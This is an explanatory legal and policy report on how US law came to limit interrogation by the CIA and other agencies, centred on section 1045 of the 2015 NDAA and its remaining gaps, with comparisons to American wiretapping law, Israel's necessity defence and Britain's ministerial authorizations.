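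Three of the eight sessions exceeded the limit of 96 hours at a stretch, the last by 42.5 hours. In his opinion, Bradbury had covered only periods of up to 96 hours and promised further advice if the CIA wanted longer. The CIA seems to have received such advice while the sessions were under way. On 24 July the Office of Legal Counsel (2007) wrote to a CIA lawyer that applying a technique to a prisoner met the legal requirements, and referred to how long he would have undergone it by two o'clock the next morning. The office sent a similar letter on 23 August, during the fourth session. A list of its documents shows two more letters to the CIA on 6 and 7 November, when the last session would have been passing its fourth and fifth days. The prisoner's name is redacted in the public copies of the July and August letters, but the dates strongly suggest that he was Rahim.

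Rahim was usually standing in shackles, in a diaper and shorts, and lived almost entirely on water and liquid meals. When he agreed to discuss past events, interrogators rewarded him with a large towel to cover his chest. By 10 September they were reporting that he found the physical methods "predictable and bearable". Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, had refused to sign an extension of Rahim's detention because he did not think the available methods would work. The agency left Rahim nearly alone for about six weeks and then tried the longest session of all. The CIA circulated no intelligence reports from his detention.

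The committee dates the end of the techniques to 8 November 2007. *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014), which the CIA director issued the day the study was released, gives December. Interrogators kept questioning Rahim until 9 December, which may explain the later date. *The Man Who Ended the CIA's Torture Programme*, by CAGE, a group that campaigns for detainees, describes an internal CIA review after Rahim's interrogation that recommended studying how other agencies and countries question prisoners.

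### Objections to the Senate study

The CIA (2014) acknowledged shortcomings and mistakes in the programme but stressed that the Justice Department had reviewed it and found it lawful. Its main reply was a memorandum to the committee's leaders dated 27 June 2013 (CIA 2013), which the agency described as a review of all 20 conclusions and 20 case studies (quoted in Zenko, *The CIA's Torture Report Response*). The main dispute is whether the techniques worked. Good Morning America quoted Brennan as saying that interrogations of prisoners who underwent them "did produce intelligence that helped thwart attack plans, capture terrorists, and save lives". The committee had examined 20 of the CIA's most prominent success stories and found each wrong in some fundamental respect, often because the information had come from another source or before the harsh treatment began.

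Brennan's sentence leaves room for both. A prisoner can give useful information after harsh treatment without giving it because of that treatment.

The committee's minority called the study "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief", repeating an earlier complaint by Brennan, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The investigators interviewed no CIA officials and used existing interview records instead. Feinstein said a criminal investigation had put potential witnesses in legal jeopardy, so the agency would not compel them to appear.

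The lack of interviews matters most for the committee's claims about what officials knew or intended, such as whether they misled the Justice Department on purpose. It matters much less for dates, head counts and hours of sleep deprivation, which come from cables that CIA officers wrote at the time. The CIA was also replying to a draft, and its *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) points out that the committee had asked for comments so that it could revise the text. Some of the CIA's objections may therefore concern passages that later changed. The study itself does not judge whether the CIA tortured its prisoners. Feinstein writes in her foreword that they "were tortured", but she gives this as her personal conclusion.

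### How much did the gap matter?

Waterboarding, the death at COBALT and nearly all the CIA's detentions came before the 2005 Act, when no statute bound even the military to its interrogation manual. The Act's exemption for the CIA therefore could not have caused these abuses. The Act left the CIA under a looser rule than the military, but a stricter one than the agency had recognized before.

The narrower claim, that the gap allowed the techniques to resume in 2007, is well supported. None of the six was on the Army's list. If section 1002 had covered every agency, Bradbury could not have approved them under the Act by weighing the danger of al-Qaeda against a prisoner's discomfort, because the section does not allow that balancing. The administration could instead have relied on the commander-in-chief powers that Bush reserved in his signing statement, or asked the Army to add methods to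 its manual, though section 1003 would still have applied to them. Officials might have tried either, but both would have been bolder and harder than writing a secret opinion on a vague standard.

One prisoner, Rahim, is known to have been harmed after the Act, compared with 38 before it. The gap also did not lead to many prisoners being sent to the CIA. Nearly all transfers after the Act were from the CIA to Guantanamo, including Rahim's in March 2008.

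## How did Congress extend the interrogation rule to every agency, and whom does it still miss?

Congress first tried to hold the CIA to the Army manual while the agency was still holding a prisoner. The intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2008, H.R. 2082, would have barred every intelligence agency from using any interrogation method that the manual did not authorize. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that this included methods that were otherwise legal. The bill would therefore have ended the balancing that Steven Bradbury of the Office of Legal Counsel had used to approve six techniques in July 2007.

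Both houses passed the bill, but Bush vetoed it on 8 March 2008, arguing that the CIA needed methods of its own, and the House failed to override the veto. A bill on withdrawing troops from Iraq contained the same restriction. The House passed it in November 2007, but its supporters in the Senate could not end debate and bring it to a vote. Neither bill became law, so the CIA's legal position did not change, although the agency moved its last known prisoner, Muhammad Rahim, to Guantanamo in March 2008.

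### Obama's order of January 2009

Executive Order 13491, which Obama signed two days after taking office, applied the manual to every agency holding prisoners in an armed conflict. It also required the CIA to close its detention sites and never run one again, though it exempted places "used only to hold people on a short-term, transitory basis". Agencies had to notify the Red Cross of anyone they detained in an armed conflict and give it timely access to them. The order made Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions the minimum standard of treatment for all these detainees.

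The order also let interrogators rely on the manual but barred them from relying on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009, including its secret opinions. Interrogators could therefore no longer rely on Bradbury's 2007 opinion, five months before the Office of Legal Counsel withdrew it. The Attorney General could lift the bar by issuing new guidance.

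Obama asked a task force of senior officials to study whether the CIA should eventually get different rules. According to the Center for Victims of Torture's *McCain-Feinstein Anti-Torture Amendment* (2015), the task force, which included the CIA, unanimously concluded that the manual and existing law-enforcement methods offered "adequate and effective means of conducting interrogations". The CIA did not get separate rules. But the next president could have revoked the whole order without Congress, and it gave prisoners no right to enforce it in court.

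### What section 1045 added

Six months after the Senate published its study of the CIA programme, Senators Feinstein and McCain sought to put the order's main limits into statute. They proposed an amendment to the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the Senate adopted it 78 to 21 on 16 June 2015. Roll Call's *Senate Adopts Amendment Banning Torture* reported that 32 Republicans voted in favour. Jeff Sessions, who had opposed the 2005 rule because the Army could rewrite the manual, voted no again.

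John Cornyn of Texas objected that the 2005 ban on cruelty already made the amendment unnecessary. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015), Feinstein had already argued before the vote that government lawyers had found the CIA's techniques consistent with that ban and could write such opinions again. The events of 2007 support her. Bradbury had even treated the fact that the manual bound only the military as evidence that Congress tolerated harsher methods elsewhere. A single rule for all agencies would remove that argument. CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein in September 2015 that the agency strictly followed Obama's order and supported making its key provisions law.

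Obama signed the NDAA on 25 November 2015. Section 1045 of the act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–92* (2015), protects anyone "in the custody or under the effective control" of a US officer, employee or other agent, and anyone held in a US facility in an armed conflict. Interrogators may use on them only the techniques the manual authorizes and lists.

The section is stricter than the 2005 rule in two ways that matter for the CIA's old methods. It covers "any treatment related to interrogation", so it applies to guards who keep a prisoner awake between sessions as well as to the interrogator. It also requires interrogators to use each listed technique only under the conditions the manual sets.

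Where the manual requires approval from a Defense Department official, the head of any other agency must set up a "substantially equivalent" process. The CIA's director therefore designs the agency's own chain of approval. But neither the director nor the President can approve a technique that is not on the list, because the section contains no waiver.

Section 1045 leaves some doubt about whether its interrogation rule covers contractors. The rule mentions only officers, employees and other agents, while the section's Red Cross provision also names contractors and subcontractors. Senator Patrick Leahy and General David Petraeus, a former CIA director, both understood the amendment to cover contractors. A contractor who questions prisoners for an agency is probably an "other agent", though a defence lawyer could argue that the difference in wording excludes contractors.

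Undoing the limit now takes an act of Congress. A later law that conflicted with section 1045 might override it without mentioning it, although courts are reluctant to find implied repeals. Congress protected the 2005 ban on cruelty against this kind of repeal but did not do the same for section 1045.

### Red Cross access

Section 1045 also requires any agency that detains someone in an armed conflict to notify the International Committee of the Red Cross and give it prompt access to the detainee. The 2005 Act did not require either step. The CIA had kept Abu Zubaydah off American bases partly to avoid declaring him to the Red Cross, and the new requirement removes that reason for holding prisoners elsewhere.

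Seven human-rights groups argued in June 2015 that under the amendment no prisoner could have been "hidden away" at a CIA site without Red Cross access. They were right about the law for prisoners of an armed conflict, but the clause does not apply to anyone else. Agencies carry it out "consistent with Department of Defense regulations and policies", so the Pentagon has some say over what counts as prompt access. An agency that breaches the clause by concealing a prisoner also hides the breach, because the Red Cross cannot ask to see someone it does not know about.

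### Federal law enforcement

The section's largest exemption is for police work. The limits on interrogation do not apply to officers, employees or agents of the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or "other Federal law enforcement entities".

The Senate had passed a narrower version of the amendment. The 9 June text in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015) repeated the conditions in Obama's order, which ruled out force, threats and promises. House and Senate negotiators dropped those conditions and added Homeland Security by name.

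Feinstein asked McCain on the Senate floor whether this allowed coercion, and he said it did not. Their exchange, in the Congressional Record (2015) for 7 October, was meant to leave a clear record of what the sponsors intended. McCain argued that law-enforcement agencies already had strict rules of their own, because they question people to get statements that a court will admit, and that the Army had not written its manual for their work. Since at least 2004, FBI policy had barred attempts to get a statement "by force, threats, or promises".

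McCain described the existing rules accurately, but they are weaker than a statute. Congress limited the CIA by statute and left the FBI's ban on threats and promises to an executive order and a handbook. His reason is also weaker for some interrogations. An agent who questions a prisoner abroad about a coming attack may not plan to use the answers in court, in which case the risk of losing a confession will do little to restrain him. The 2005 ban on cruelty, the criminal law and the Constitution still apply.

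The exemption also covers everyone at Homeland Security, including staff who do no police work. Of the eighteen members of the Intelligence Community, it appears to exempt four: the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office, Coast Guard Intelligence and the intelligence office at Homeland Security. McCain said that the CIA and the Defense Department could not claim it. That leaves it unclear whether the exemption covers military detectives, such as those of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, who belong to the Defense Department but enforce federal law.

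The exemption lifts the restrictions "in this subsection", which deals only with interrogation. The duty to report detainees to the Red Cross is in the next subsection, so it still applies to an FBI team that detains someone in an armed conflict.

### Custody outside armed conflict

Whether the manual applies outside armed conflict depends on how one reads a few words at the end of a list. The section protects a person who is either

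- in the custody or effective control of a US officer, employee or other agent; or
- detained in a US facility, "in any armed conflict".

Feinstein told the Senate that the words about armed conflict limit only the second item, and that anyone in US custody is therefore protected in wartime or peacetime. She called this "a very important change" from Obama's order, which covered armed conflict only. The statute's layout supports her reading because it attaches those words to the second item, whereas in the order they follow both items and plainly apply to both.

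One argument against reading the first item without an armed-conflict limit is that the limit in the second would then have very little effect, because nearly everyone held in a US facility is also in the custody of a US officer. Courts dislike readings that make words in a statute nearly redundant. The second item would still matter for people whom foreign guards hold at a site the United States controls. Summaries of the provision have tended to assume the narrower reading, including Roll Call's report of the vote and PolicyRisk's *Limitation on interrogation techniques*, a commercial copy of the statute with a short summary. Feinstein's is the better reading of the text, but McCain did not address the point in their exchange, and one senator's explanation does not bind a court.

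The answer would matter, for example, for a suspected foreign spy whom the CIA detained overseas with no connection to a war. On the narrower reading, only the general law would limit the agency's methods, and Bradbury found that law's constitutional standard very flexible. On either reading, the agency would not have to notify the Red Cross.

### Prisoners in foreign hands

Section 1045 protects people in US custody or control but does not mention transfers. An agency can therefore end the protection by transferring the prisoner, as Ted Stevens warned in 2005.

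Obama's order had only directed the task force to study transfers and make sure that they did not lead to torture or have the effect of "undermining or circumventing" American obligations of humane treatment. This was the right question to study, but the instruction did not forbid any transfers.

Existing limits on such transfers come from general law. The Convention Against Torture forbids sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing he would be in danger of torture, and a 1998 statute makes this US policy. Because both concern only torture, neither plainly bars transferring a prisoner to a service that would keep him awake for three days or slap him, if that fell short of torture. Officials also have to judge the danger in advance, often relying on the receiving government's promises.

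Joint questioning is harder to classify. If a foreign service arrests a man on its own territory and a CIA officer sits in the room and passes questions to the interrogator, the man is in foreign custody, so the manual does not protect him. But if the CIA chose the prison, paid the guards and decided when he could leave, he might be under American "effective control", or the guards might count as US agents. The Act defines neither term. Even the federal crime of torture requires that the victim be in the offender's custody or physical control, though someone who helped could be charged with conspiracy.

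The same limit excludes people who are free to leave, such as an informant meeting a CIA officer in a hotel. A list of techniques for questioning prisoners would make little sense in such a meeting.

### Rewriting the manual, and the dispute over Appendix M

Section 1045 refers to the manual in force on 25 November 2015 "or any similar successor". The Army can still change the manual's contents, and Feinstein acknowledged that an administration could revise part or all of it at any time.

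Congress made harmful revisions to the manual harder than they were under the 2005 rule. The manual must stay public, so the Army can no longer put techniques in a classified annex, and the Defense Secretary must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. Any successor must also be "similar", and an edition that allowed waterboarding would hardly be similar to one that bans it by name. But Congress did not say how much the Army could change before a manual stopped being similar.

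The Secretary must also review the manual every three years and revise it as necessary so that it complies with the law and involves no use or threat of force. The Senate's original text required the first review within one year. The final wording, "not sooner than three years", sets an earliest date but no deadline. The Center for Victims of Torture described this as a duty to finish the review within three years. McCain acknowledged the confusion and said the negotiators expected the review to be finished on or shortly after the three-year mark.

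Feinstein said the negotiators had made two minor changes, to the law-enforcement clause and the timetable, but they had also weakened the standard for the manual's review. The June text would have required the manual to reflect "current, evidence-based, best practices" for getting reliable and voluntary statements. The final law requires only that the manual's methods be lawful and free of force or threats. It also ordered the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a team from several agencies that questions important terrorism suspects, to report publicly on methods that work without force, but the Secretary does not have to adopt the group's recommendations.

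The weaker standard affects the manual's most disputed technique, separation, which is covered in Appendix M and is meant to stop prisoners from agreeing on a story or teaching one another to resist. In 2014 the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the convention, told the United States that the appendix's minimum of four hours' sleep in every 24 amounted to authorizing sleep deprivation, because separation can last 30 days and be renewed. The committee also objected to putting goggles or blindfolds and earmuffs on prisoners in the field to prolong the shock of capture.

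In the Army's favour, four hours is a minimum, not a recommended schedule, and the ban on cruelty applies to everything in the manual. But a prisoner who got only the minimum would sleep 120 hours in 30 days, half of what he would get at eight hours a night. The committee also pointed out that limiting sleep does not stop prisoners from talking to each other, an objection that is hard to answer. A review for force or threats could leave the technique in place, though a review of whether it produces reliable, voluntary statements might well have led to its removal.

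By tying every agency to the manual in Section 1045, Congress added Appendix M to the CIA's permitted methods. The appendix allows far less sleep deprivation than the four days Bradbury approved, but critics now have to object to a technique that a statute refers to. In their statement supporting the amendment, human-rights groups said the manual still needed improvement.

### One suspect, four questioners

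Suppose that American soldiers capture a man abroad during an armed conflict. Over the next month four services question him.

| Who questions him | Who holds him | Only techniques in the manual? | Red Cross notice and access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military interrogator | US military | Yes, under the 2005 Act and section 1045 | Yes |
| CIA officer | CIA, at a short-term site | Yes, under section 1045 | Yes |
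| FBI agent | US military again | No | Yes |
| Partner service's officer | Partner service | No, unless the US keeps effective control | No US duty once custody ends |

The second row shows what Congress changed. In 2007, transferring a detainee from the military to the CIA would have replaced the manual with the loose constitutional standard. Now the manual's list applies before and after the transfer. Obama's order forbids the CIA to run a longer-term detention site, so the agency can hold the detainee only for a short time.

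The FBI agent may go outside the list, but the order bars him from using force, threats or promises. He also cannot have the soldiers use harsher methods for him. If he asked the guards to keep the man awake for two days, they would be carrying out treatment related to interrogation, and they have no law-enforcement exemption. Section 1045 bases the man's protection on his custody and the agent's exemption on his employer.

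The manual would protect the man if a partner service sent an officer to question him at the American base, because he would still be in US custody. That protection would end once he was handed over to the partner, and the CIA could then send the partner a list of questions and get answers without having to follow the manual. CIA staff would still be subject to the general law on torture and conspiracy.

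### The position in late 2026

Section 1045 was still in the code in spring 2026. PolicyRisk's copy, updated on 6 April, has the same operative wording that Congress enacted in 2015. An official page of the United States Code, authenticated on 11 March 2026, still printed Executive Order 13491 among the notes to the 2005 Act. These copies are good evidence that the statute is still in force and somewhat weaker evidence that the order is, because a president could have revoked the order since then without Congress.

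Revoking the order would change less now than it would have in 2009. The CIA would still have to follow the manual and give the Red Cross access to prisoners held in an armed conflict. But Congress did not copy the whole order, so the ban on CIA detention sites would disappear, along with Common Article 3 as an express minimum standard, the bar on relying on the old legal opinions, and the order's conditions on FBI questioning. The CIA could again hold prisoners for long periods, provided it kept to the Army's techniques.

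The 2006 edition of the manual appears to be the latest published. If the three-year intervals are counted from November 2015, reviews were due in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and the next is due in November 2027. The Act requires the Secretary to publish revisions but not the review itself, so an unchanged manual could mean either that the Pentagon reviewed it and found nothing to fix or that it did no review.

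For years, Congress has also used defence appropriations acts to bar spending that breaks the torture statute, the 1998 law on transfers, or sections 1002 and 1003 of the 2005 Act. The ban makes a breach of those laws a misuse of public funds as well, but it adds no new limit on interrogation. It covers only the money in the act that contains it, and Congress has to renew it every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 (2026) was still a draft, dated November 2026, and had no legal force.

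## Do security services need separate rules, and have separate rules held?

Congress put the CIA under the Army manual in 2015, but the arguments for separate rules persist and apply to surveillance as well as interrogation. Bush made the case in *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval* (2008), when he vetoed an earlier attempt to impose the manual on the CIA. He wanted to keep the CIA programme "separate and classified", and wrote that he was not defending any particular technique and that the programme no longer included waterboarding.

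### The case for exemption

Bush mainly argued, as he had in 2006, that terrorists learn to resist the methods they know about. A prisoner who knows the worst that can happen can decide to wait it out. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *CIA Interrogations and Army Field Manual* (2008), Senator Christopher Bond said that al-Qaeda had copied everything in the Army manual into its own manuals. Senator Orrin Hatch thought the greatest advantage of the CIA's techniques was that nobody outside knew what they were.

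The CIA's director, General Michael Hayden, argued that the agency and the Army do different work. Human Rights First's *Hayden* (2007) transcribes an exchange in which he said that the Army wrote its manual to train large numbers of young people to question prisoners on a fast-moving battlefield. The CIA, he said, questioned a few senior al-Qaeda leaders, using specially trained interrogators who were 43 years old on average. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA chief confirms use of waterboarding* reports that he later told senators it made no more sense to impose the Army's interrogation rules than to "take the Army Field Manual on grooming and apply it to my agency".

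Another argument concerned emergencies. In the House debate on overriding the veto, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008 Veto Message* (2008), Representative Mac Thornberry borrowed a scenario from the journalist Stuart Taylor. The CIA has caught Osama bin Laden or a senior lieutenant, intelligence suggests that a massive attack is imminent, and the question is whether it should be illegal to yell at him, turn up the air-conditioning, serve him only cold food or pretend to be an interrogator from another country. Thornberry said the bill would ban all of these. He was wrong about the last one, which the 2006 manual allowed, but his other examples point to a real drawback of a closed list, which can rule out mild methods along with cruel ones.

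Officials also feared that oversight would expose secrets. Bush objected to giving Congress detailed reports on interrogation methods and the legal advice about them. He also objected to compiling a single inventory of the most sensitive secret programmes, because it could serve as a "roadmap" to them. In 1972 the government told the Supreme Court that asking judges to approve security wiretaps would endanger informants and agents, since a clerk and a stenographer would also learn about the operation.

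Hayden, like Bush, complained that the Geneva Conventions were vague. A narrower list of war crimes did not satisfy him, because he would still have had to tell an officer that he did not know whether an act violated the conventions, but that the officer would probably never go to court for it. "I wasn't looking for a carve out; I was looking for a definition," he said. This is a good objection to a loose standard, but not to the Army manual's closed list.

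### What commanders and interrogators replied

General David Petraeus, the coalition commander in Iraq, wrote to his troops on 10 May 2007 after a survey suggested that some were unwilling to report abuse by fellow unit members. Human Rights First's *What Sets Us Apart from Our Enemies Is How We Behave* (2009) prints the letter. Petraeus told them that torture was illegal and that history showed it was often "neither useful nor necessary". He wrote that a man under extreme physical pressure may talk, but what he says may be of doubtful value, whereas the manual's techniques "work effectively and humanely".

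By 2015 Petraeus had also run the CIA, and he supported extending the manual to the whole government. In a statement published by Human Rights First (2015), he said that the harm from going beyond the manual "far outweighed the value of the information gained". His opinion carries weight because he had led both military forces and the CIA, which had once followed different interrogation rules. But it rests on his experience rather than a comparison of methods, and most of the prisoners his forces questioned in Iraq were not the senior al-Qaeda figures Hayden had in mind.

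Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the intelligence committee, told the Senate in February 2008 that FBI agents had recently interviewed the al-Qaeda leaders formerly in CIA custody and gathered enough to build cases for trial. Both the bureau and the military had told his committee that they did not need the CIA's techniques. Senator Ron Wyden said he had asked FBI director Robert Mueller whether non-coercive questioning could get urgent information from a prisoner who knew about a coming attack, and that Mueller had said yes. The FBI interviews cannot fully show that non-coercive questioning works on its own, though, because the CIA had already interrogated these men.

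Rockefeller also doubted that the emergency in Thornberry's scenario had ever happened. He said that once a terrorist is captured, the other plotters change their plans, and that nothing in the CIA's secret briefings had convinced him that coercion had prevented an imminent attack. Bush's veto message credited the programme with helping to stop plots against a Los Angeles skyscraper and Heathrow Airport, but the Senate committee's later study rejected both claims. Rockefeller warned that coercion could instead produce false information, citing a prisoner named al-Libi, who had said that Iraq was training al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons. The administration used the claim to argue for war. Al-Libi later recanted, and the CIA concluded that he had made it up.

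Forty-three retired generals and admirals opposed methods that Americans would find unacceptable if an enemy used them on captured US troops. Bond replied that al-Qaeda beheaded its prisoners whatever the United States did. He was probably right about al-Qaeda, but governments that care about precedent may also capture American soldiers and CIA officers.

In 2006 the Pentagon considered classifying part of its interrogation manual. Human Rights Watch (2006) warned that a secret section would create a separate regime for "enemy combatants" and lead soldiers to believe that these prisoners had fewer protections. After weighing the benefits and drawbacks, the department published the whole manual, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported. Such secrecy is also hard to maintain, because released prisoners can describe what happened to them.

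Hayden said in 2007 that nobody had consulted the CIA about the manual. Five months later, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that the CIA was among the agencies that had reviewed and commented on it. If she was right, the agency had a chance to ask for more techniques before publication.

The arguments for exemption support different remedies. If secrecy is the problem, Congress can pass a classified list and have its intelligence committees check it. Better-trained interrogators might justify a longer list. Bond said that the CIA's techniques were "different from but no harsher than" the Army's. If so, a secret list would have met his concern. Neither secrecy nor better training justifies replacing a list with a standard that the government's own lawyers interpret in secret. Those who argue from emergencies do want permission to go further than the ordinary rule, and governments have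 differed over who holds that permission.

### American wiretapping: a secret court

The federal wiretap law of 1968 required investigators to get a court order, but one paragraph said that nothing in the law limited the President's constitutional power to protect the country against overthrow or other "clear and present danger". The Nixon administration read this paragraph as permission to wiretap without a warrant. It relied on that reading in the case against three people charged with conspiring to destroy government property. One of them, Plamondon, was accused of bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and government wiretaps had picked up his conversations.

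In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), no justice of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to uphold the surveillance. The case is usually called *Keith*, after Damon Keith, the trial judge who had ruled the surveillance unlawful. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the reservation gave the President no power, because Congress had "simply left presidential powers where it found them". The government therefore had to show that the Constitution allowed the wiretaps, and the Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant before surveillance of domestic threats.

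In his opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Powell answered several arguments that Bush and Hayden would make decades later. The government said security threats were too subtle and complex for judges. Powell replied that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, one might doubt that they had probable cause. He answered the concern about leaks by pointing out that judges already handled espionage and sabotage cases, that only the government takes part in a warrant hearing, and that it could supply the clerical staff. He also refused to rely on officials to restrain themselves. He said that reviewing wiretaps afterward would miss every one that never led to a prosecution, and that the government might be tempted to use security surveillance to watch its political opponents.

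The Court accepted that security surveillance might need different procedures from ordinary police work, and it did not decide what rules applied to foreign powers and their agents. The government had already cited foreign affairs to justify wiretapping the Jewish Defense League, an American group. The trial court in *Zweibon v. Mitchell* accepted that justification, but the appeals court rejected it in 1975 because the group was not working for or with a foreign power.

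Congress filled the gap with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, which repealed the 1968 reservation and set up a special court that meets in secret. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to show a judge probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, but it did not need evidence of an ordinary crime. In an emergency, the Attorney General could start at once and apply to the court afterwards, originally within 24 hours. The Act also allowed fifteen days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declared war. It made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of such surveillance, and officials who deliberately conducted surveillance that neither law authorized could go to prison.

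The court rarely refused an application, so its approval rate is weak evidence of how strict it was. Better evidence comes from the weeks after 11 September 2001. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the CIA's director, George Tenet, asked Hayden, who then ran the National Security Agency, whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden answered that it could do nothing more within its existing authority, which shows that the agency had been treating the law as a limit.

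Bush then authorized the agency to intercept international communications without a court order if there was a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. He also approved other activities that remained classified. He renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time with an intelligence assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff came to call these assessments the "scary memos".

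One lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the legal justification. He acknowledged that FISA was worded as exclusive, but argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally restrict the President. He also wrote that Congress had never clearly said it meant to limit the President's power over national-security searches. He did not mention the fifteen-day wartime clause, which suggests that Congress had considered war and set a limit for it. He also left out *Youngstown* (1952), the leading Supreme Court case on conflicts between presidents and Congress.

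Almost nobody could correct Yoo. Bush personally decided which officials outside the programme could know about it. For more than a year, the only people at the Justice Department who knew, apart from the FBI, were Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and one intelligence lawyer, so even Yoo's supervisor did not know. Ashcroft approved the programme on the day he learned of it.

After Yoo left in 2003, his successors found that he had described some of the classified activities inaccurately, and they could find no legal basis for others. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme, and the White House counsel signed the renewal instead. James Comey, the Deputy Attorney General, and Jack Goldsmith, who led the Office of Legal Counsel, drafted resignation letters. Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme "after reviewing the plain language of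 the FISA statute". Within a week Bush changed some activities and stopped others.

The officials won only part of the argument. Goldsmith's office found a new legal basis for intercepting al-Qaeda's communications in the 2001 law that authorized military force, and the interceptions continued without court orders. The New York Times revealed them in December 2005. The special court began approving them in January 2007, and Bush let his last authorization expire the next month.

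In 2008 Congress required any future exception to FISA to come from a statute that expressly authorizes surveillance, which closed the loophole Goldsmith had used. It also expanded the government's power by letting the special court approve general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad, without a separate order for each target. The Inspectors General noted that this authority was broader than the one Bush had claimed for the interceptions he acknowledged. The court regained its role partly because Congress changed the law to fit the programme. Congress has since renewed the authority several times, always with an expiry date.

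The secrecy also seems to have reduced the programme's usefulness. The CIA's inspector general found that too few working-level officers had access to the programme to make full use of it. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that its information generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though Hayden believed the programme would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers. Private lawsuits did little to enforce the law. In 2010 a judge ruled that the government had unlawfully wiretapped an Islamic charity and its lawyers, but an appeals court threw out the award because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims against the government.

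### Israel: a defence that became a procedure

Israel's General Security Service, or Shin Bet, had separate interrogation rules from 1987. A commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, found that the service's interrogators had lied to judges for years about how they got confessions. Landau wanted the lying to stop, but he concluded that "a moderate measure of physical pressure" could be lawful under the criminal-law defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. He listed the permitted methods in a secret annex.

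On 6 September 1999 the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, ended that regime. It held that the service had only the ordinary power to conduct a reasonable interrogation. Interrogators could not shake prisoners violently, make them crouch on their toes, or tie them hooded to a low, tilted chair while loud music played. A prisoner might lose sleep during long questioning, but interrogators could not keep him awake to break him. In the 2008 debate, Rockefeller quoted the judgment's acknowledgment that a democracy "must often fight with one hand tied behind its back".

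The court ruled that an interrogator who used force in an emergency could still plead necessity if charged, but that the government could not use this defence to write rules permitting force in advance. This answers Thornberry's scenario by making the interrogator bear the legal risk, which should discourage him from using force in all but the most desperate cases. The court left the Knesset, Israel's parliament, free to authorize such methods by statute within constitutional limits, but the Knesset has not done so.

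Interrogators soon faced less risk of prosecution. Within weeks the Attorney General issued guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute, and the service developed a procedure for consulting senior officers before using what it called special methods. An interrogator who follows such a procedure is no longer improvising in an emergency. In 2017 the Supreme Court accepted the consultation procedure and refused to order a criminal investigation into the interrogation of As'ad Abu Ghosh. In 2018 it rejected a similar petition from Fares Tbeish and did not require the attack to be imminent.

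The 1999 ruling still seems to have reduced the number of people harmed, at least at first. B'Tselem, an Israeli human-rights group, had estimated that the service used such methods on at least 850 Palestinians a year. In 2002 the newspaper Haaretz quoted a senior official of the service as saying it had used exceptional methods on 90 people since the ruling. One figure comes from a critic and the other from the service, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

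Outsiders find it hard to check these claims. A 2002 law requires the police to record interrogations of people suspected of serious crimes, but it exempts interrogations of security suspects. The Knesset passed the exemption as a temporary measure and kept extending it. In 2013 a government commission recommended filming the service's interrogations. The government instead chose an unrecorded live video feed that a Justice Ministry supervisor could watch. When a prisoner complains of abuse months later, the investigator therefore has little evidence for checking the interrogators' account. By the early 2020s the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, had counted more than a thousand complaints since 2001 and no indictments.

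Conditions in Israeli custody have since become much worse. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture expressed deep concern about reports of organized and widespread torture of Palestinian detainees since October 2023. Many of those reports involve soldiers and prison guards, who never worked under the security service's special procedure.

### Britain: permission from a minister

Under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a British Secretary of State, usually the Foreign Secretary, can exempt intelligence officers from criminal and civil liability in Britain for acts abroad that the minister has authorized. The power covers MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and, since 2001, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's work and that their likely consequences are reasonable. An authorization normally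 lasts six months and can cover a single operation or a class of operations.

Section 7 is a waiver, but it does not require notifying Parliament of each use. A judicial commissioner reviews authorizations afterwards. The text does not exclude torture, although successive governments have said they do not take part in, encourage or condone it.

British problems with interrogation mostly concerned what officers did while other countries held the prisoner. In January 2002 MI6 told its officers in Afghanistan that the law did not require them to intervene when American forces abused prisoners, because the prisoners were not in British custody. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published its findings on the period from 2001 to 2010 in *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* in June 2018.

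| What the committee found | Cases |
|---|---|
| British personnel saw others mistreat a detainee | 13 |
| They kept supplying questions or intelligence after they knew of or suspected mistreatment | 232 |
| They received intelligence from detainees they knew or should have suspected had been mistreated | 198 |
| MI5 or MI6 paid, or offered to pay, towards another country's rendition operation | 3 |

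The committee found no evidence that British officers had physically abused prisoners themselves, though in two cases they were party to abuse by others. These counts are probably too low, because the government would not let the committee question officers who had been on the ground, so the committee ended its inquiry early.

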